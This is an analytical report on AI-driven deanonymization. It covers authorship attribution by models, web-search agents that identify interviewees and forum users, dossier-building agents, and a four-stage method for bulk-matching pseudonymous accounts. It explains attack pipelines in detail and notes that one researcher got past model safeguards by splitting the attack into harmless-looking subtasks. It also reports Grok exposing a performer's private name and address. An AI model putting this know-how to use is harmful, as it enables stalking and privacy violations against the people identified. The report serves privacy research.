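Language models can also compare texts by their content. Lermen and colleagues built a system that extracts identifying details from posts and then reasons about whether two accounts belong to the same person.

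### Kelsey Piper's test

A model needs no writing samples or list of suspects to name the author of a single text, because it supplies the candidates from memory. The likely mechanism is parametric recall. During training, the model learns to predict the next word on a vast number of pages, many of which carry a byline or username. It can learn to associate a name with certain subjects and turns of phrase, and then produce that name when given a new text with similar features.

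In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word opening of a political column. It named her as the most likely author. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She got the same result for the column on a friend's computer and through the API, the programmers' interface, so the model was probably not relying on her account details. SFist (2026) dates her announcement to April 17 and quotes her as saying that earlier models generally gave "flattering wrong answers". The columnist Megan McArdle had a similar experience with 1,132 words of an unpublished novel, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

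These results show that the model can sometimes identify a writer from the text alone, but they are little evidence of how often it does. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for every essay from her circle would have passed every test she ran on her own writing. Claude showed signs of this tendency when Piper gave it a message by a friend who publishes little, and it guessed Piper and another member of the same chat group. Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the model attributes similar writers' work to Piper because she is the best-known example of her niche's style. One of Piper's readers suggested instead that the model had learned that she often plays this guessing game.

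Writers who get a startling result are more likely to publish it. Stevens (2026) reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude reliably named even a very minor internet personality from two new paragraphs about a wrestling move. The prompt strongly encouraged Claude to name someone, but Stevens could not get the name from the prompt alone. Mills, who has blogged for more than ten years, was not identified even from a post that accidentally included the blog's title. To estimate how often AI systems can identify writers, testers need many authors who were not chosen for their fame.

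### The single-text study

Desai and colleagues ran such a test in autumn 2026 on 18,677 texts. The models received one text at a time, with no web access, tools, candidate list or writing samples.

The largest set was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The conference never made the reviewers' identities public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had been the conference's program co-chair and ran this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own reviews. The other texts were public but posted after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The team removed bylines and similar direct clues. The table shows how often two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and two competitors named the right author.

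| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Contributed reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Language-technology papers | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |

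Fable 5.2 came out after the team collected the public texts, so its later training could in principle have included some of them. That cannot explain the results for Opus 5.5, which was already public when the texts appeared.

The ICML task was easier than naming an arbitrary stranger. A review's text shows that a machine learning researcher wrote it, and the 3,342 reviewers were mostly the kind of people who publish. The scoring also accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50%.

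In the Reddit test, the model had to name the account that posted each comment, and usernames are usually pseudonyms. The danger is that someone's throwaway account could be linked to their main one, though an attacker who wanted a real name would still have to find out who owned the main account. The test did not include throwaway accounts, and people may write differently, or about other things, when they are hiding their identity.

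### Who gets named

The study's most quoted Reddit figure, 69%, applies only to the most active users. The researchers grouped comments by how often the commenter had posted in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
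| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Even the lower rows do not represent Reddit as a whole. Every comment contained at least 200 words, and most came from forums on technical or academic subjects. Fable 5.2 named 79% of commenters on a forum about the programming language C++ but 13% on one about anthropology. Active users also contributed more comments, and counting each user equally lowers the model's overall Reddit score from 31% to 24%.

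Better-known fiction writers were also easier to identify. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of every story by someone whose books had more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings, but it did so for only 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile. Among the contributed reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior researchers 66% of the time and the other four 23% of the time. These results agree with Piper's informal finding that Claude could not name friends who had published little.

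Nobody outside the AI companies can count how often a person appears in a model's training data, so Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3, without showing them the text. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, when an account that Opus 5.5 had identified was paired at random with one it had not, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time (counting ties as half). Posting activity predicted identification less well, at 78% on the same measure.

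The ratings are less useful for ruling people out. Gemini 4 Argon named the right user for 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of those comments came from accounts it had rated as largely unfamiliar. A tester who treated those accounts as safe would have missed more than half of the model's correct identifications.

Another experiment suggests that the models have learned how particular people write. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. The researchers then asked it, in separate queries, who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it was familiar with and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition.

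### More reasoning, weaker memories

Models can be set to do more or less reasoning before they answer. Desai and colleagues varied this setting in a test on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy.

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
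| Moderately familiar | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Extra reasoning helped most with accounts the model knew slightly. That group had only 19 accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on such accounts. This may be because reasoning gives a model more chances to retrieve a weak memory. That would also explain the small gain on unfamiliar accounts, where the model has no memory to retrieve.

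In the main tests, the researchers ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and most of the other models at medium effort, so the results probably understate what an attacker could achieve. The attack would also be cheap. The researchers estimate that their tests on human authors cost about $2,700, which is roughly three cents per answer across five models and 18,677 texts.

### Style or content?

A model might name a paper's author by knowing who works on its topic. To check this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that a detector had classified as human-written and, for each, asked Opus 5.5 to guess one junior and one senior author. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. For public journal reviews, it identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract,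 and 28% from the review itself.

The models therefore use more than the topic, but this does not show that they recognise style, because a full paper also contains more content, including the earlier work it cites. Citations can be very revealing in reviews, because reviewers sometimes recommend their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who did this and 17% of the rest. The researchers could not run either check on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval did not cover it.

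The models' own explanations cannot settle how they identify a writer. In the study, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates, citing both its clipped sentences and its theme. But Piper found that the explanations she received were often nonsense. One explanation from Claude was that people in her social movement famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts.

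Changing the style while keeping the content gives better evidence. When another model rewrote the texts to disguise their authors, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the contributed reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Style seems to matter a great deal for reviews, but a paper's content is often enough to identify who wrote it.

### How far an attacker could trust the answers

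Only 31% of Fable 5.2's answers on Reddit comments were correct, but an attacker could still use them because the model's confidence ratings largely separate the correct names from the wrong ones. Each model was tested on naming the writer and rating its confidence in that name. Over all the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time. A quarter of its answers had a confidence rating of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who discarded the rest would keep about four-fifths of the correct names.

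Desai and colleagues conclude that an attacker who relies on the strongest model's confident answers will "be right almost every time". That overstates the accuracy at this cut-off, where more than one name in eight was wrong. However, only 0.3% of all Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. The method's reliability also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 25% for 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right.

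Repeating the question also helps separate correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were correct. An attacker who accepted only unanimous answers would have been right 77% of the time without using the model's stated confidence.

The study did not give the same texts to human experts or older programs, so it is harder to estimate how much the new models improve on them. Earlier software could identify who wrote 73% of papers from their text and references, but it chose from a limited set of candidates. The new models' clearest advantage is that an attacker no longer has to assemble that set or collect writing samples.

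### Testing without web access

Without web search, models would keep much of their ability to identify people who have published a lot, because the knowledge is in their weights. Deleting old posts would not remove that knowledge. Models could refuse to answer, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused for fewer than 2% of the texts when used through the API. Fable 5.2 refused far more often in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API.

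Turning off search protects people who have written little in public, at least from current models. A test without search measures what the model recalls from training, and repeating it with search shows how much searching adds, as in Wen and Li's experiment with artificial interviews. Both versions need authors with very different amounts of public writing, because columnists are at greater risk than people who publish little, and testing only one group would misrepresent the risk to the other.

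Testers also have to make sure that the model is using only the text. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. One of Piper's readers kept getting the wrong names, but Claude repeatedly named Piper after the reader deleted a list of favourite writers from the saved preferences.

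## Agents that search the web for a person

Most people have written too little in public for a model to recognise their style, but many have left facts about themselves online, perhaps on an employer's website or in a conference programme. An agent with web search can look for those facts and build a list of suspects as it goes, so it doesn't need to start with one.

### How the search works

The agent first searches for people who fit the most unusual clues in the text, then checks each candidate against the other clues. Finally, it gives a name, usually with a confidence rating, or abstains.

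Suppose the speaker in a redacted interview is a marine biologist who studies seal hearing, finished a doctorate around 2015, once worked in a museum and now works at a small aquarium. The agent searches for research on seal hearing and finds three authors.

| Clue | Author A | Author B | Author C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies seals' hearing | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctorate around 2015 | no, 2003 | yes, 2014 | yes, 2016 |
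| Once worked in a museum | yes | unknown | yes |
| Works at a small aquarium | yes | no, a university | unknown |

A and B each contradict a clue. C contradicts none, but the agent has not found where C works now. A cautious agent would look for C's current employer and name no one if it found nothing, while a bolder one would name C at once.

Deciding when to abstain is harder on the web than in a closed dataset. The Netflix attack scored every record, so it could measure the gap between the best and second-best matches. A web agent sees only the people its searches return. If the right person has no public profile, someone else may look like an excellent match only because the searches found nobody better.

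### Scientists in a public dataset

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. An AI system conducted the interviews and asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. Few people work on any one research problem, so the answers were full of quasi-identifiers.

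Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to match these projects to published work. A model first picked out 24 interviews that seemed to discuss a publication. An agent then searched for publications that fit each interview, rated its confidence in each match on a five-point scale, and explained which details agreed with the interview and which did not. Li repeated the searches until they produced no new top-rated matches.

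Seven interviews had a match with the top rating. Li compared the interviews with the publications and accepted six of the matches because details such as methods, timelines and team make-up agreed. The seventh interview seemed to describe a paper that was still under review. The agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors, so the interviewed scientist may become identifiable once the new paper appears.

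Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Li had similar success by typing requests into ordinary chatbots with web search. The models' safeguards did not stop the attack, because Li had divided it into tasks that each looked harmless.

Finding the publication does not always identify the speaker. Some of the six matches were theses, which have one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview reveals which part of the work the speaker did. Anthropic did not publish the participants' names, so Li could not confirm any of the matches. The 24 interviews were also the most promising ones, and the six matches represent only about 5% of all 125 scientists.

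Identification could still hurt these people, because some had admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills and others had criticised their colleagues. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have expected anonymity anyway. In the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

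### Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues attacked the same dataset in February 2026 without dividing the task into harmless-looking parts. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers accepted nine after checking by hand. In the other two cases, the interview contradicted the academic profile of the person the agent had named. The nine matches exceed Li's six, but Lermen and colleagues tried more interviews, and their success rate of 27% was close to Li's 25%.

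The test used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A model summarised everything each user had posted, including facts it inferred. It then removed names, usernames, personal websites and code repositories from the summary. The agent received the edited summary and searched the web for the person it described.

The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on nearly all the others. Its precision was 90% and its recall 67%. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, precision ranged from 72% to 90% and recall from 25% to 52%.

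The edited summaries still included institutions and the names of people connected to the user, and every user had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find. Most pseudonymous accounts would therefore be much harder to identify.

On harder targets, the agent would probably answer less often and less reliably. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrongly more often on ordinary profiles than on the ones they tested. If they are right and the agent still names the wrong person for 7.4% of profiles, it would misidentify the owners of 74 out of 1,000 ordinary accounts. If its recall were only a quarter as high, it would name 167 owners correctly, and its precision would fall from 90% to 69%.

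The experiment also cannot show how much of the matching the model did, because the search engine may have done much of it. The researchers later replaced the web with fixed lists of candidates, partly for this reason.

### Interviews with known answers

Li's first study showed that an agent could find convincing matches, but not how many were right or how many it had missed. Wen and Li first extended the attack to all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, using the small model GPT-5.4-mini. It gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 cases it had found the published dataset instead of a person. The researchers then repeated the promising searches up to four times and kept the 43 interviews (3.4% of the total) for which the same person kept coming up. Repeating a search removes lucky guesses, but it would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

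Their 822 artificial interviews solved this problem, because the researchers knew whom each one was based on. When thirty human evaluators tried to tell a sample of them from real interviews, they were right 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular reasoning and search settings. An agent could run up to 10 searches per interview, but it never received results from the Reddit forum where these people had introduced themselves. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews.

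That score is generous in two ways. An agent could offer several names and get credit if any of them was right, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash offered 2,087 names for the 822 interviews. The scoring program would also accept a similar name, such as "Michael Jackson" for "Michael Johnson", though such near misses are probably rare.

Only 18% to 45% of the names offered by each of the six strongest configurations were right. An attacker could do much better by keeping only the names that the agent rated as high or very high confidence, of which 89% to 97% were right. Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, was that confident about someone in 39% of the interviews. This filter did not work for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "very high" answers were right 97% of the time, but its "high" answers were right only 44% of the time.

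Agents had more trouble finding the person than recognising them. When the right name appeared anywhere in the search results, they gave it as their answer 91% of the time (80% for Llama 4 Maverick and more than 88% for every other model). But even the best configuration got the right name into its results for only 53% of the interviews. With perfect judgement about those results, it would have identified only about another 5% of the interviewees. Better searches could add far more, although more searching did not reliably help. The five best configurations were almost equally accurate, but the slowest took six times as long as the fastest.

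A search can also confirm a guess the model already made from memory. Wen and Li detected these cases by checking whether the agent had searched for the person's name before any result showed it. They then repeated the test on the same interviews without search.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the right name before seeing it | 22.4% of interviews | 20.9% |
| Share of these still correct without search | 81% | 80% |
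| Saw the right name in results, then searched for it | 19.1% of interviews | 20.8% |
| Share of these still correct without search | 25% | 18% |

For these two models, memory and search therefore contributed about equally. The Gemini models, and GPT-5.6 Terra with extended reasoning, relied more on search and found the name in their results three to five times as often as they guessed it before searching. Search also made the models more confident. Without it, Kimi K3 was highly confident about someone in 12% of interviews, down from 39%, but its highly confident answers were about as accurate as before.

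The risk varied greatly by occupation. Averaged over all configurations, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. When they gave a confident answer, it was correct 90% of the time for professors and 48% of the time for actors. Wen and Li explain that public indexes connect a professor's employer, field and publications, whereas an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. The way they wrote the interviews may also have contributed, since an actor's interview included on average a quarter of the facts they had collected about that person, compared with more than two-fifths for journalists and authors.

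When an agent saw the right name but still chose wrongly, it named another real person 82% of the time, rather than giving a vague description.

The interviews drew on the subjects' own public pages, so the 47% to 48% success rate does not apply to the general population. Stronger models than those tested were available by late 2026, so the rate is also not an upper limit for people like the subjects.

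### From a name to a dossier

The attacks on interviews and forum accounts use clues to find a person's name. An attacker can also start with a name and compile a dossier on that person. The target may never have used a pseudonym or had anything redacted, so the only protection lost is practical obscurity, the difficulty of finding and combining scattered information about someone.

Identifying a person and compiling a dossier on them also go wrong in different ways. An identification is either right or wrong, and an agent that isn't sure can abstain. A dossier contains hundreds of statements, so it can describe the right person and still include false claims or facts about someone with the same name. Attackers can combine the two tasks, first identifying an account's owner and then looking up that person's family and address.

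Sometimes a person's name is the private information. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012, CyberScoop reported. She said her legal name had not been public before, and that other AI systems then spread her private information online.

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes dossiers on named people using only sources that anyone can query online. In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study, Antipov (2026) writes that these sources include social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks. The agent starts with a name and enough information to distinguish the person from others with the same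 name.

The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. More than a quarter thought the information could do serious harm.

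The agent found some things the volunteers thought nobody could find. It worked out that one man's relationship with his partner had overlapped with an earlier one, which he said "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". It deduced another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and included the house number. It also identified a third volunteer's father, although neither he nor she had ever written publicly that they were related.

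The agent inferred the secret, which none of these people had published, from separate facts. Other people may have posted some of those facts, so someone who checks only their own posts could easily miss the risk. The agent also went beyond ordinary web search, for example by guessing the addresses of unlisted parts of a website.

About 80% of the volunteers found at least one such surprise, and the median number was 11. Press accounts differ on what was counted. Antipov describes facts that the volunteers considered extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, describes facts that shocked them. A fact can be shocking without being hard to find, so the figure is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

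About 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. In a detailed check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. One dossier identified a family's Facebook page for its cat as the profile of the volunteer's sister. Another contained a false claim that the volunteer had exaggerated achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin someone's career.

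爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements could have caused serious harm, so even a low error rate can be dangerous in a long document. At a 3% error rate, a dossier of 400 statements would contain 12 false ones, and one or two of those could cause serious harm. A reader who has checked a few of the true statements may well believe the false ones too.

The volunteers' overall ratings are less informative than the detailed check, because they can recognise false statements about their own lives but cannot easily judge how long an investigator would take to find true ones. More than a third of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and they may have had different opinions from those who did.

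One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information online beforehand. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship. The agent noticed the contradictions and wrote that its target was deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the claim about the girlfriend had any effect, and checking it used 5% more of the budget. This was a single attempt with mild falsehoods, so it does not show how the agent would handle a careful campaign of deception.

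### The comparison with private investigators

Paleka and colleagues also gave the agent and three professional investigators the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

| | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
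|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent therefore matched the investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost. The investigators could use AI, so the gap between the agent and an investigator working without AI may be even larger.

The 78% does not show that the agent is more capable than a skilled investigator. The investigators spent only about four hours on each person, and the agent's score rose by 23 percentage points when it had a larger budget. An investigator with another 20 hours would probably have found more too. The rules also prevented the investigators from interviewing witnesses or visiting places, which they might do in a normal case.

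The best evidence that the agent was more capable than the investigators is that it answered 15 questions that none of them did. It may have tried methods they would not have thought of, but they may also have run out of time. There were only seven people to investigate, so one person with an unusual online trail could account for several of the 15.

Nobody has run a similar comparison for identifying unknown people. Li, Lermen and colleagues, and Wen and Li did not ask human investigators to work on the same interviews or accounts as the agents. Matching scientists to their papers requires understanding many specialised fields, so the agent may have an advantage there, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

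The evidence so far mainly shows that agents make this work cheaper. They also let people with no training in investigation do work they could not have done alone, and let skilled investigators cover more people. Dossiers on 1,000 people would cost about $2.2 million if an investigator spent 30 hours on each at $72 an hour, while the agent could produce them for about $100,000.

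## Matching pseudonymous accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the web works on one person at a time. An attacker who has two large collections of profiles can instead try to match all of them, as in the Netflix attack. A company might link forum accounts to its customer list, or a stalker might look for a known person's secret account. The Netflix attack relied on structured ratings data, but most of what people write online is ordinary text. Lermen and colleagues developed a bulk method for such text alongside their web-search agent.

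### The four stages

The stages of matching accounts are extract, search, reason and calibrate. Suppose a woman who repairs clarinets abandons a forum account and opens a new one a year later. An attacker has the old account and 10,000 newer ones, and wants to find which of the newer ones is hers.

In the extract stage, a language model summarises each account's posts as a list of personal details, such as a job, a town or a hobby, and drops generic remarks. If the model leaves out a telling detail, the search cannot use it. Some people also reveal too little to summarise.

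The search stage turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

| Account | Summary | Embedding | Similarity to old account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old account | Repairs clarinets, lives in Halifax, Nova Scotia, keeps greyhounds, is learning Welsh | 0.80, 0.60, 0 | |
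| Candidate 1 | Plays the clarinet, lives in Halifax, Yorkshire, keeps greyhounds | 0.60, 0.80, 0 | 0.96 |
| Candidate 2 | Repairs woodwind instruments, lives on Canada's Atlantic coast, adopts retired racing dogs, reads Welsh novels | 0.96, 0.28, 0 | 0.94 |
| Candidate 3 | Restores motorcycles, lives in Texas, collects records | 0, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.36 |

To compare two accounts, the attacker multiplies the numbers in each position and adds the results. For candidate 1 this gives 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. This sum is the cosine similarity because the squares of the numbers in each embedding add up to 1. A computer can do this for millions of pairs, whereas paying a language model to read every pair would be very expensive.

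The search has ranked the wrong account first, because candidate 1's summary looks more like the old account's. In one of the real tests, with 10,000 candidates, the search ranked the right account first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. The attacker therefore keeps a shortlist. The later stages cannot find the right account if it is not on the shortlist.

In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlisted summaries and picks the best match. Candidate 1 lives in a different Halifax and plays clarinets rather than repairing them. Candidate 2's summary matches every clue, though it uses different words, so the model picks that account. To save money, the attacker can have a cheap model choose from the shortlist and a stronger one check only the chosen pair. This stage fails when several candidates fit equally well.

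If the model's confidence scores are well calibrated, the attacker can use them to decide which matches to keep. Suppose the attacker repeats the process for ten old accounts, and every owner has a new account in the pool. The model proposes five matches, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the fourth is wrong. If the attacker keeps only the matches that score above 0.8, all three are right, so precision is 100% and recall is 30%. Keeping all five raises recall to 40% but lowers precision to 80%.

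Choosing the cut-off requires correct answers, which Lermen and colleagues had. A real attacker would have to set it using accounts with known owners and hope that it worked equally well on the others.

An attacker with thousands of proposed matches can also rank them in a tournament. A model compares two proposals at a time and picks the more plausible one, and each proposal's rating rises or falls with its results. Under the rating system the researchers used, a proposal rated three times as high as another should beat it 75% of the time. They ran 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons on roughly 5,000 proposals, for a total of about 37,500. Comparing every pair would have taken about 12.5 million comparisons. The tournament needs a large batch of proposals, so it doesn't help an attacker who is looking for one person.

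### LinkedIn and Hacker News

The first experiment tried to find known people's pseudonymous accounts. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News data, and searched for each person among about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

At 99% precision, the method reached 45.1% recall, making about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. The adapted Netflix attack found one person, which is 0.1% recall.

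### Film fans and old accounts on Reddit

The second experiment resembled the original Netflix attack more closely. It used 9,781 people who had discussed films in 2024 in Reddit's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each person's posts in the large community as one account and their posts in the smaller ones as another. A language model turned the posts into film reviews with titles, dates and ratings. It usually had to estimate the ratings from the tone. The profiles contained no other personal details.

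This was much harder. The method linked 8.5% of people at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. The result depended heavily on how many films a person mentioned in both places.

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

At 90% precision, these rates amount to about 830 linked people. Talking about many films greatly increased a person's risk of being linked, but only 116 of the 830 had ten or more films in common.

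The third experiment split Reddit users' histories in time, to imitate someone who abandons one account and later opens another. The researchers discarded a year of comments in the middle of each history so that the two halves would not discuss the same events. Each half had at least 100 comments. The researchers then looked for 5,000 people among 10,000 later accounts, half of which belonged to other users.

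The full method linked 67.3% of people at 90% precision, close to the best figure of 68% in the study's summary. At 99% precision it linked 38.4%. These accounts were easier to match than the film reviews because they contained hundreds of comments, which could be on any subject.

### Which stage contributes most

Lermen and colleagues also ran shortened versions of the method. The table shows recall for each version.

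| Test and precision | Adapted Netflix attack | Extract and search | With reasoning | With reasoning and tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, 90% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 54.2% | not used |
| Hacker News, 99% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 45.1% | not used |
| Reddit over time, 90% | 0.4% | 38.3% | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Reddit over time, 99% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 38.4% |

The researchers emphasise the jump from 4.4% to 45.1% on Hacker News, which they attribute to reasoning. But the reasoning step changed two things at once. The language model chose the match, and its confidence score replaced a cruder measure, the gap in similarity between the top two candidates.

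The Reddit test measured the effects of selection and ranking separately. At 99% precision, letting a model choose from the shortlist added only 4 percentage points, while ranking the proposals in the tournament added 18. Much of the gain on Hacker News may therefore also have come from knowing which matches to trust. At 90% precision, where the attacker can tolerate more mistakes, extraction and search together contributed more than selection and ranking combined. Nobody tested the search on unsummarised posts, so the contribution of extraction alone is unknown.

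A tournament does not always help. In the film test, the researchers used a small model to rank matches that a much stronger model had already scored. At 99% precision, recall was 0.7% with the tournament and 3.1% with the stronger model's scores.

### Was the older method a fair comparison?

The study's summary compares the new method with "the best non-LLM method", but the only non-LLM methods tested were three adaptations of the 2008 Netflix attack, two of which discarded most of the available information.

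For the Hacker News test, the researchers reduced each person to a list of 332 possible attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers and schools. The method could not use a rare hobby, however revealing it was. It still ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, or about 50, but it could not distinguish those matches from its mistakes, so almost none remained when 90% precision was required.

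The Reddit test over time used an even weaker baseline, which used only the communities where each account had posted. This baseline also favoured accounts that posted in many small communities, regardless of the target.

The film test was the fairest comparison because both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the older method identified nobody and the new one identified 2.8% of people. But the model that checked the new method's chosen match also read the full profiles. In the researchers' simplified example, it relies on remarks about an actor and a scene, which a table of ratings would not contain.

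Software that compares writing style would have been a stronger baseline for the Reddit accounts. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested a program that matched anonymous blog posts to 100,000 blogs, using features such as the frequency of common words. The program's first guess was right 20% of the time. Limiting it to high-confidence guesses raised precision to over 80% but halved recall to about 10%.

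The program did worse at matching two different blogs by the same person. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a post announcing the study, gives an accuracy of about 12%, and a precision of just over 50% when recall is halved. These results come from different data, so they don't show how the program would have done on Reddit, but they do show that older software could match some free text in a pool slightly larger than the Hacker News one. The new method is probably much better than that software, but not by the factor of 450 you get from comparing 45.1% with 0.1%.

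### What happens in a larger pool

Adding candidates makes matching harder because more of them resemble the target by chance. Lermen and colleagues measured this by repeating the Hacker News test with smaller pools. At 90% precision, recall fell from 82% with 100 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. They fitted a straight line to the results, using the logarithm of the number of candidates, N:

recall = 98.35% − 8.88% × log₁₀(N)

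Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers the result by about 9 percentage points. The fitted line gives 45% for one million candidates and 27% for 100 million, and the researchers present both figures as estimates. For the Reddit test over time, a similar line, fitted to only three pool sizes, gives about 35% for one million.

A straight-line forecast can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a better-founded method in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. As in their analysis of the Weld case, an attacker has a one in k chance of picking the right person from k people who share the same known details. In a pool of six people, three of whom are unique and three of whom share the same details, the average chance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 6, or 67%. As the pool grows, more people share their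 details with someone else, so the average chance falls.

How quickly accuracy falls as the pool of candidates grows depends on two numbers, one for how much the details distinguish people on average and one for how unevenly that distinctiveness is spread. If everyone is about equally distinctive, accuracy drops sharply because nearly everyone starts to have lookalikes at around the same pool size. If some people are far more distinctive than others, accuracy declines slowly.

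For example, suppose a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. The scaling law predicts 21% for a pool of 10,000, whereas a straight line on a log scale of pool size would predict 61%.

Neither team applied the law to the Hacker News results, but a rough fit is possible. The slow decline suits the version of the law in which distinctiveness is very uneven. Fitted to the measurements, it is approximately:

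recall = 102.2% × N^(−0.0536)

| Candidates | Measured | Straight line | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 54.4% | 55.5% |
| 1 million | | 45% | 49% |
| 100 million | | 27% | 38% |

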